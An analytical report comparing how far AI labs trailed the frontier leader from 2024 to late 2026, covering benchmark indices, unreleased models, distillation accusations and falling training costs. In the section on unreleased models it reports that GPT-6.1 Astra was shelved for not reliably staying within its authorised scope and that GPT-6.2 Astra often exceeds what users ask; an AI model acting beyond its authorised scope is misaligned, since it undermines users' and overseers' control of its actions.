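OpenAI led for about 80% of the time between February 2024 and June 2026, including three stretches of six to seven months. Anthropic went 21 months without leading. The seven-week median fairly measures how fast a model goes out of date, but a company can lead for much longer.

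A company can also lead for a long time without being far ahead, if it keeps releasing a better model just before its rivals match the last one. A clearer measure of the distance is the number of days between the release of each leading model after GPT-4 and the release of the first model from another company that scored at least as high. For the 16 models that another company had matched by June 2026, the median is 90 days. The shortest gap was 16 days, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to o3, and the longest was 216 days, from o3 to Gemini 3 Pro.

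Tiny score differences can change these figures a lot. Grok 4, from xAI, missed o3's score by 0.15 points in July 2025. If that counted as a match, the time another lab took to match o3 would be 84 days instead of 216. Epoch AI counts any increase in score as a change of leader, and notes that some leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

Epoch AI also recalculates the whole index occasionally. In the September data, Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7. In the data behind the 17-model count, GPT-5.5 Pro leads by 161.3 to 161.0, and OpenAI stays ahead through the summer.

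### Six labs on 1 September 2026

The September data are the most recent that put all six main Western closed developers on one scale. For the four trailing labs, the lag in this table is the time since any company first released a model with the same score as theirs. OpenAI was the first to reach its score, so its lag is the time since Claude Fable 5 overtook it.

| Lab | Best model | ECI | First matched or beaten by | Lag on 1 September 2026 |
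|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | None | Leader |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | Claude Fable 5 | 84 days |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 180 days |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 208 days |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 208 days |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | o1 | 623 days |

The order of Google, xAI and Meta is uncertain. Each score could be off by about two points either way, which is nearly two months of progress at the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year. Google's position is also based on a small, fast model, because the latest Pro version in the data dates from February.

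Some Chinese developers matched or outscored the closed American labs Google, xAI and Meta that summer. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 157.3, slightly above Google's best model, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scored 156.4, slightly above xAI's. DeepSeek tied with Meta.

Among all developers in the data, two (Anthropic and OpenAI) were within three months of the leader on 1 September, five were within six months and ten were within twelve. The five also included Google, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, all 180 days behind, so another week without a new model would have put them outside six months. The ten also included xAI, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and the American start-up Thinking Machines.

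### The lead from September to December

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, scores Astra at 166 on the ECI and Fable 5.1 at 164. That two-point gap is about seven weeks of progress at the recent pace. On the software engineering version of the index, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164.

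Google was still well behind in late October. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 on version 5 of its Intelligence Index, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol at 55, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon next at 50. Google took the lead less than two weeks later with Gemini 4 Carbon, but Claude Fable 5.2 then passed it with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* dates the release of Fable 5.2 to 9 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later, and it scored 62, two points above Carbon.

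According to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), those two models are the top two on the ECI. When Hong tried them on Epoch AI's work, both fell short of the standard the institute expects of its own employees.

The three-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra depends on Fable's effort setting. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the top models tie at 62 when Fable 5.2 runs one setting below its maximum. Effort settings can affect scores more than the choice of company does. In October, Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort, for $0.98 a task, and 58 at maximum effort, for $10.04 a task. GPT-6.1 Sol came within three points of that maximum-effort score for $1.27 a task. A lab can therefore raise its score by a few points by letting its model run longer, if its customers will pay for it.

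Other tests put different companies first:

- **GDPx**, a set of 206 professional tasks from SemiAnalysis, has GPT-6.2 Astra in first place. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, nevertheless call it bad at software engineering.
- **Arena**, the ranking by users' votes, had Google in the top three places in the last week of November, with Gemini 4 Carbon first. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists Meta's Muse Wonder fourth and no OpenAI model in the top ten.
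- **The nine tests inside version 5 of the Intelligence Index** had leaders from five companies in October. Anthropic led four, OpenAI two, and Google, Meta and Moonshot AI one each.

Arena is a poor guide to lags. Claude Opus 4.6, from February, scores 1503 points and Fable 5.2, from November, scores 1502, so voters barely distinguish two models that are nine months apart and differ widely on capability tests. The other results are harder to dismiss. They suggest that the leading companies have different strengths, which a single index combines into one ranking whose order depends on how the index weights them.

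By early December three companies were within three months of the leader, since OpenAI and Google had both held or nearly matched the top score on the Intelligence Index within the previous five weeks. Moonshot AI was 93 days behind on Raschka's Progress Index chart, and Amazon was 177 days behind. Neither index has an equally recent figure for Meta, xAI or Mistral.

### Do the trailing labs catch up or fall away?

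Meta, xAI and Mistral have taken different paths since 2024. The lags below use the same September 2026 data and are measured on each model's release date.

| Lab | Model | Release date | ECI | Lag at release | Points behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 129.0 | 33 days | 1.0 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 6 April 2025 | 133.0 | 206 days | 11.6 |
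| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 152.6 | 141 days | 6.0 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August 2026 | 155.2 | 181 days | 7.3 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 9 April 2025 | 139.1 | 113 days | 5.6 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 146.9 | 84 days | 0.6 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 17 February 2026 | 152.1 | 91 days | 4.1 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 156.2 | 188 days | 6.3 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 | 24 July 2024 | 127.5 | 106 days | 2.5 |
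| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 7 May 2025 | 135.3 | 237 days | 11.7 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 28 April 2026 | 142.5 | 497 days | 19.2 |

Meta fell far behind the frontier, then closed most of the gap. It was close to the frontier in mid-2024, but Llama 4 trailed by almost seven months on release day, and Meta then had no new model on the index for a year. The day before Muse Spark came out, Meta's best public model was at a level other companies had reached nearly 19 months earlier. Muse Spark cut that gap to less than five months. Meta had in the meantime rebuilt its AI work around a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

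Meta has not closed the rest of the gap on the ECI, where Muse Spark 1.2 was again about six months behind. The lag for the first Muse Spark is uncertain, because an earlier edition of the index scored it two points higher, at 154.6, which would make the lag 118 days. Muse Wonder, Meta's newest large model, did well on Arena and had the best score in October on GDP.pdf, one of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index, but neither result can be converted into a lag in months.

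xAI almost caught up with the leader in July 2025 and has lost ground since. Grok 4 was less than a point behind o3-pro, then the leading model. A year later xAI was about six months behind. Its next model, Grok 4.7, entered Arena's ranking for front-end web development in 29th place in late November, below models from Alibaba, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Tencent. That is one test of one skill, but it gives no sign of a recovery.

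Mistral's lag has roughly doubled with each model in the table, from three and a half months to eight, then sixteen. Medium 3.5 scored seven points more than Medium 3, but the frontier rose by almost 15 points over the same period. Mistral may have a stronger model than these figures suggest, since the data include no release from its Large series after November 2024.

A lab can recover after falling a year or more behind, as Meta did, or drop back after almost catching up. But only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have led the ECI since GPT-4, and they have overtaken one another repeatedly. Google, for example, was six months behind in September and had taken the lead by early November.

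### Models that the public cannot use

All these lags start on the day a model goes on sale, but its developer has had it for longer. Among models with firm dates for both events, OpenAI's o3 had the longest wait between first published results and release, at 117 days. During that wait, Google took the public lead for 16 days with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scores 144.6. The released version of o3 scores 147.1. OpenAI may have improved o3 after publishing the first results, but if it didn't, Google led only among publicly available models.

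METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and included it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Anthropic announced the model in April and gave it only to selected defenders. It first opened a model from the same family to all its customers on 9 June, when it released Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI lists the early Mythos Preview without a score, so the model has no place in the sequence of leaders. If Mythos Preview was already as capable as Fable 5, Anthropic was ahead of every public model two months before it took the lead on the index.

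On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its own safety framework, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI opened the model to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and rolled out GPT-6 to everyone in ChatGPT on 7 October. It still restricts its strongest hacking tools to approved users. PYMNTS reports that GPT-6 Cyber, which only vetted security customers can use, found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser.

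In late September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI did release GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model from the same generation, which was three points behind the leader in October. Nobody outside the company can say how much better the withheld model was. OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later, and thezvi complains that it too often goes beyond what the user asked for.

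On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by another unreleased model (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026). Many of them include proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warns that the rest could contain errors. OpenAI's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, came from the same model. No index of public models includes this model.

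| Model | First documented | First outside access | General release | Shortest possible wait for the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20 December 2024 | Not documented here | 16 April 2025 | 117 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (METR's test) | April 2026, selected defenders | None; Claude Fable 5 followed on 9 June | About 70 days, to Fable 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026, limited organisations | 7 October 2026 | 61 days |
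| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September 2026 (reports that OpenAI had shelved it) | None known | None; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November | 50 days, to GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Model behind the 722 manuscripts | September 2026 | None by 6 October | Not known | 48 days, if it became GPT-6.2 Astra |

These are minimum waits, because each model existed before the date anyone first mentioned it. Developers rarely publish the date they finished training a model or began using it themselves. Fable 5.2 is typical. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that the evaluators AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested it before its release, but gives no dates.

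Restricted access can hide an ability even when the model is on sale. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one model with different safeguards, so Fable's public scores are a fair guide to the model's general ability, but not to its hacking ability, because Fable often refuses such work. Most customers cannot use Mythos 5.2, which scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench in Anthropic's own results, compared with 61.0% for GPT-6 Astra, as Journal du Net reports.

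### Adding a hidden lead to a measured one

Suppose that a leader and a follower both use their models privately before they release them. The time between the two companies first having the capability is then

real lag = measured lag + leader's delay − follower's delay.

By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 when Moonshot AI published its weights on 4 November. If Anthropic had Fable 5.1 working 60 days before release, about as long as the documented wait for GPT-6 Astra, then Anthropic reached that level 124 days before outsiders could download a matching model.

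But Moonshot AI also had its model before it published the weights on 4 November. It had been selling access since 23 October, and its staff must have had the model before that. If Moonshot AI had Kimi K3.1 Pro for 30 days before publishing the weights, the real lag between the companies is 64 + 60 − 30 = 94 days. The 60 and the 30 are both assumptions. If they were swapped, the real lag would be 34 days, about half the measured 64.

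Which release delays to count depends on the question. An estimate of how long defenders have before a capability is open to everyone should include the leader's release delay only if defenders have access during it, as they did with Mythos Preview. It should leave out the follower's delay, because nobody can download an unreleased model. A comparison of the companies themselves has to count both delays.

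The documented delays are longer for the leaders. OpenAI's and Anthropic's range from about seven weeks to almost four months, while Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks and Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights twelve days after its launch. This suggests that measured lags for open-weight models are too short, perhaps by a month or two. But American labs publish more about their unreleased models, so a Chinese developer could have a much stronger model in testing without outsiders knowing.

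When Anthropic, OpenAI or Google set a new record, a rival typically took 90 days to match it. A company may hold a model for that long before releasing it, so counting unreleased models could erase a public lead. On 6 October, when OpenAI published its manuscripts, Claude Opus 5.5 was the best public model on the Intelligence Index. Within six weeks Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released something stronger, so all three probably had a better model in development or testing that day, and the public ranking could not have shown which of them was ahead.

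Any one of the three could have a long hidden lead, but only by delaying release for an unusually long time. If one company held back its best models for four months and its rivals held theirs back for two, its hidden lead would be two months, on top of whatever gap the public scores showed. To gain a hidden lead of a year, it would have to hold back a model through several rounds of its rivals' releases and give up the revenue from selling it. That makes a year's lead unlikely for a company that depends on customers, but a company that valued a model more for its own research than for sales would have less reason to release it.

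## How do capabilities pass from leaders to followers?

A follower that trails by a few months has seldom worked everything out for itself. It can read the leader's papers, hire the leader's staff, build on open models, train on the leader's outputs, or steal from the leader. Falling costs also make every capability cheaper to reproduce. Researchers have measured this fall in costs across dozens of models, but the evidence on staff moves and theft is mostly anecdotal.

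### Papers, staff and proof that something works

When a developer publishes a method, anyone with enough hardware can repeat it. The leading labs now publish much less than they used to. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but released almost no such information about GPT-4 in 2023 (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*).

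Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct a method from limited public information. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release.

Researchers who change employers also take unpublished methods with them. Pilz and colleagues think this had become the main way that efficiency gains spread, but they offer no data. These moves may not favour followers. Some researchers have gone from OpenAI to Mistral, for instance, but others leave poorer labs and universities for the richest companies, which pay more. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

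A follower also gains from knowing that something can be done. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because one lab's success makes others willing to spend heavily on the same idea. OpenAI published little about how its first reasoning model, o1, worked, yet several labs had their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 used about a tenth of o1's training compute, although its figure for o1 is a guess. How quickly the other labs followed fits the four-minute-mile explanation, but staff, papers and o1's own answers could also have helped them.

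### Open releases that others build on

An open-weight release gives other developers a whole working model. They can train it further on their own data, or use it to produce training data for a different model, without paying for the original training run.

Developers use this channel heavily. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper published by a US congressional commission, counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen series on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The count is weak evidence of capability, since many derivatives are probably small adaptations. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports industry talk that China's other top labs keep up by starting from DeepSeek's open base models and doing only the later stages of training themselves. This is hearsay, but it would explain why several Chinese labs reach similar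 levels at similar times.

Western developers learn from Chinese releases too. Cloutier and colleagues stress that rivals eventually reverse-engineer every advance, whoever makes it. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid competitors to train on their models' outputs, so for an American company that wants to train on a strong model's outputs, a Chinese open-weight model may be the easiest lawful choice. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia, cites Inkling, a Western model that drew on the Chinese model Kimi. Sequoia describes a chain in which American capabilities allegedly reach Chinese labs without permission and then return legally as open weights.

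Open releases don't necessarily narrow the gap between leaders and followers, because the leading labs can copy open models as easily as anyone else. The releases do more to keep the followers close to one another.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Even a developer that copies nothing directly will find an old capability cheaper to reproduce each year. Chips do more calculations per dollar, and better training methods get more performance from each calculation. Pilz and colleagues write the performance p that a developer gets from investing i dollars as

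p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where f_h converts dollars into calculations and f_a converts calculations into performance. Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance needs less and less money, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys more and more performance, so the developer with the largest budget reaches each new level first.

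*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that hardware improves about 1.3 times a year and algorithms about 3 times, for a combined improvement of roughly 4 times a year. Suppose a leader spends $640 million on each training run, a mid-sized company $40 million and a university group $2.5 million, and that all three have the same methods. The table shows how much each model would have cost to train at today's prices and with today's methods, in millions of dollars.

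| Developer | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader ($640 million per run) | 640 | 2,560 | 10,240 | 40,960 | 163,840 |
| Company ($40 million per run) | 40 | 160 | 640 | 2,560 | 10,240 |
| University group ($2.5 million per run) | 2.5 | 10 | 40 | 160 | 640 |

The company reaches the leader's present level, 640, after two years, and the university group reaches it after four. That is the access effect. Over the same four years the leader has moved from 640 to 163,840 without spending any more per run, which is the performance effect. The company is always two years behind. In general,

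lag = log(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency),

or log 16 ÷ log 4 = 2 years for the company. If efficiency rose 16 times a year instead of 4, the lag would be one year, but it still would not shrink over time.

Real leaders increase their budgets over time. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest investors double their spending on training compute every two years. At that rate, the leader in the example would be spending 32 times as much as the company after two years, and the lag would have grown to two and a half years. Keeping methods secret lengthens the lag further. A ceiling on useful performance shortens it. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra spending there improves performance very little and followers catch up.

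### How fast does the cost of a fixed capability fall?

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photos, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to Pilz and colleagues. Estimates for language models are less certain because most developers keep their training compute secret.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the decline with an early version of the method behind the ECI. They assumed that

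C = k log F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They took k from three families of Llama models, each of which Meta trained with one recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

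The range around that figure is 1 (no progress) to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which is estimated from only twelve models. The Llama 3.1 family alone implies a fall of about 20-fold a year, and the Llama 2 family alone implies about 4-fold.

In December 2025, a member of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, used a more direct method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the paper finds the models that reached it with less compute than any before them and draws a line through their compute estimates. The slope shows how fast the compute needed for that score fell. The median across scores is a factor of 16 a year, and an average that gives more weight to scores with better data is about 60.

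| Estimate | Yearly fall in training compute | Range | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 1 to 50 | 15 months |
| Epoch AI newsletter, best guess | 10 times | 2 to 50 | 12 months |
| MIRI, median across scores | 16 times | Not given | 10 months |
| MIRI, overall judgement | 20 times | 2 to 200 | 9 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | Not given | 7 months |

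The 60-times figure is fragile. At a score of 45, the fitted decline is about 30,000 times a year. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach that score, using an enormous amount of compute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less. Training methods did not improve tenfold in that week. A commenter on the full post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B accounted for the whole result. Removing both lowered the average to 44 and left the median at 16, which satisfied the commenter on that point.

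The method picks the model with the lowest compute estimate at each score, so a mistakenly low estimate will pull the line down. Developers may also have trained newer models towards the benchmarks, and reasoning models shift some of the cost from training to use. The price of running models falls more slowly, by 5 to 10 times a year after accounting for the number of tokens, which the author treats as mild evidence for a lower figure. The median of 16 seems a better guide than 60.

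Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold fall in cost each year and suggests that much of it comes from better training data. Some of that data consists of answers written by stronger models, so the measured fall partly reflects distillation and the two channels overlap. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models and still found a sixfold fall, but developers don't always reveal which models they distilled.

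### Why catching up costs less than leading

The leader has to find out what works, while a follower can skip many of the failed experiments. Epoch AI reports that AI labs use most of their compute for experiments. Its *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago team's review of past advances, which found that the largest ones needed a lot of compute to develop and test. A follower can wait until someone else has run those tests. By then it can also buy better chips, and it may have a stronger model to learn from.

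Followers still have to do some of the experimentation themselves. The Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. Published ideas often leave out the details that make them work at scale, so each lab has to rediscover those details.

Copying takes time as well as money. According to Epoch AI, even a lab that understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own. Moonshot AI began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro 52 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model it matched. Moonshot AI therefore probably started its main training run before Fable 5.1 was public, and could have learned from it only late in training, if at all. The shortest measured lags depend on followers pursuing the same ideas at the same time as leaders.

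Epoch AI doubts that a follower can overtake the leader by copying. The follower would need innovations of its own, and the leaders have more compute to look for innovations.

### Distillation

Distillation originally meant training a small "student" model to reproduce the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gives to each possible next word. Outsiders who use a closed model through an API usually see only the text it produces, so in the current disputes, distillation means collecting many of its answers and training on them.

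A teacher model's answers are most useful in the middle of training, after the student model has learned from general text and before it practises on tasks that a program can check. They show the student what a good solution looks like, so that its first attempts at those tasks succeed often enough for it to learn from them. The teacher can also write the practice tasks or grade the student's attempts.

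DeepSeek used its open-weight R1 model to train several Qwen models. R1 scored 97.3% on MATH and 71.5% on GPQA, a science benchmark. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% and 62.1%, while one with 1.5 billion scored 83.9% and 33.8%. The smaller model retained mathematical technique much better than scientific knowledge.

### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of extracting Claude's abilities. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, breaking Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on commercial access from China.

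| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says the lab wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Written-out reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid politically sensitive content |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, data analysis, control of a computer, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the coordination of software tools |

Anthropic says the labs bought access from resellers that spread requests over thousands of accounts and replaced each account that Anthropic closed. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

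Anthropic identified the labs from network addresses, payment patterns and details attached to the requests, some of which it matched to particular employees. Outsiders cannot check these records. Anthropic also competes with the accused labs and campaigns for export controls, which it says the extraction undermines. None of the three labs had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

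A White House memorandum of 23 April then accused foreign companies of running covert distillation campaigns. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* reports his claim that Moonshot AI had built an internal platform that switched between access routes to avoid detection. He also alleged that the company had evaded US chip controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones.

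Kratsios cited information held by the government, which outsiders cannot inspect either. The public evidence is limited. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, who found that Kimi K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that its training data included text written by Claude. But such text is now common on the internet, so the finding cannot show how much of it Moonshot AI used or whether the company collected it covertly.

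The timing also counts against the claim that Claude Fable 5 was the main source of Kimi K3's abilities. Moonshot AI launched K3 on 16 July, only 37 days after Anthropic released Fable, and *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that some experts doubted the claim for this reason. Moonshot AI had not responded publicly by 23 July. The Chinese government has called earlier accusations of this kind groundless and credits the country's progress to domestic research, investment and international cooperation.

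### What the labs and governments have done about it

In February Anthropic listed several defences against distillation. It had built software to detect the repetitive, narrowly aimed requests typical of distillation, including requests that try to draw out a model's reasoning. It had tightened identity checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the account types that the labs' resellers had exploited most. It was also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful as training data without making them worse for customers.

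It is difficult to make a model's answers less useful for distillation without making them worse for customers, because customers and distillers may both want clear, correct and well-explained answers. Detection has limits too, since a reseller can hide a distilling lab's requests among legitimate ones.

Cooperation between companies makes it harder for a distiller to move from one lab's models to another's. In April OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began using the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share data on attempted copying, The Insider reports. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai says both houses of the US Congress were advancing bills on distillation, and interprets the campaign against distillation as a sign of American unease about China's open models. In July Bessent said the administration would consider sanctions and trade restrictions against companies that took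 American intellectual property.

Refusing access is the most effective barrier to distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their strongest hacking models mainly to prevent misuse, but this also stops distillers without an approved account from collecting the outputs.

### How much of the lag does distillation explain?

Anthropic says that the accused labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but its own figures fit this claim poorly. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges but has not led the open-weight field. DeepSeek has led it but accounted for less than 1%. Z.ai, whose GLM models have also led, was not among the labs Anthropic named. However, the number of exchanges is a crude measure, since a few well-chosen exchanges may help a lab more than millions of routine ones, and Anthropic may not have detected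 them all.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a follower's compute several times more effective, though probably not ten times. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size while using a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI's small "mini" models appear to have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, but do only slightly worse on many tests. Distillation also doesn't need a large dataset. Developers have distilled R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have taken 100 billion from Claude.

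Savings in compute can be roughly converted into months of lag. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls tenfold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute should trail by about a year. A threefold saving from distillation would cut the lag to a little over six months, which is within the range of measured lags. The agreement is loose because the tenfold rate already includes some gains from distillation, and the compute gap between individual training runs may be smaller than the gap between whole companies.

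Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, thinks the effect is much smaller. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), he argues that a model gains most from practising on checkable tasks and learning from its own attempts, and that another model's answers only provide a start. DeepSeek showed this when it trained a version of R1 without any such starting examples and got a working reasoning model, though it was less efficient and slightly odd. Each lab has to do the hard parts itself, such as building varied practice tasks that a model cannot cheat on.

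Millidge adds that Western labs get similar data by paying human experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese labs could do the same at home but choose distillation because it is cheaper and quicker. His own company also distils, so he has some interest in defending the practice, but the evidence from the R1 experiment is public and does not depend on his word.

Epoch AI agrees that followers have to do this later training themselves. The two disagree about how expensive it would be to replace the lost data, and nobody has measured that cost for a leading model.

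Distillation may also make a follower look closer to the leader than it is. The April memorandum says that covertly distilled models match the originals only on selected benchmarks. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) argues that this was no longer consistently true by spring, citing GLM 5.1's cyber abilities. CAISI's tests give the memorandum some support, because DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores were uneven in a similar way to those of GPT-5.4 mini, and Epoch AI describes OpenAI's mini models as distilled. But any model trained with less compute might show the same pattern.

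The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* interprets K3's weak cyber scores as a sign of distillation from Anthropic's models, whose safeguards block the answers that would have taught K3 to hack. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, and GLM-5.3's later success at writing exploits suggests there are other ways to teach the skill.

### What happens if the leaders stop releasing?

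A follower that trains on answers from a leader's model needs the leader to keep selling access to it. If the leader kept its best model for its own staff, the follower could still learn from older models, but those would lack the new abilities. The leader would then pull ahead by more than its research alone would explain. Epoch AI raises this possibility and adds that a leader could instead sell only to selected customers.

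Other channels would also weaken. Nobody outside the leading lab would know that the new model worked unless the lab announced its results, so the four-minute-mile effect would start later. Open-weight developers who learn from Chinese models would also learn less, to the extent that those models had learned from American ones.

The damage this would do depends on who is right about distillation. If Epoch AI is right about a several-fold saving, a follower that lost it and found no substitute would fall behind by roughly another six months, by the same conversion as before. If Millidge is right, the follower would pay for human experts and more computing time instead, and the delay would be shorter. Either way, it would keep its staff and infrastructure and still benefit from the general fall in training costs. GLM-5.3 nearly matched the restricted Claude Mythos Preview at writing exploits,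 which suggests that limiting access does not stop a determined follower for long, at least in a skill where a program can check the answers.

Withholding models would make theft more attractive. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the leader's full capabilities without a training run, and needs only the hardware to run the model. Stolen code or training recipes are less useful because the thief still has to train a model. Officials who accuse Moonshot AI of stealing are referring to distillation, which yields a model's answers but not its weights.

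Pilz and colleagues warn that rival companies, governments and terrorist groups may try to steal the weights of leading models, but they do not estimate how often this happens. Successful thieves have good reason to stay quiet, and unreleased models do not appear on benchmarks, so undetected theft would make the real gap smaller than the measured one.

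## Do limits on computing power hold followers back?

A follower that has learned a method still needs chips to use it. The US government has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022, and in November 2026 it extended the restrictions to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. But Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders with far less computing power, so analysts disagree about how much the restrictions matter.

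### Training compute of leaders and followers

Epoch AI's data from May 2026 include training compute for several models on each side.

| Model | Release date | Status | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | Closed | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 142.0 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 |
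| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 24 September 2025 | Closed | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 144.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | Open-weight | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 146.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 22 December 2025 | Open-weight | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 144.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | Open-weight | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 148.2 |

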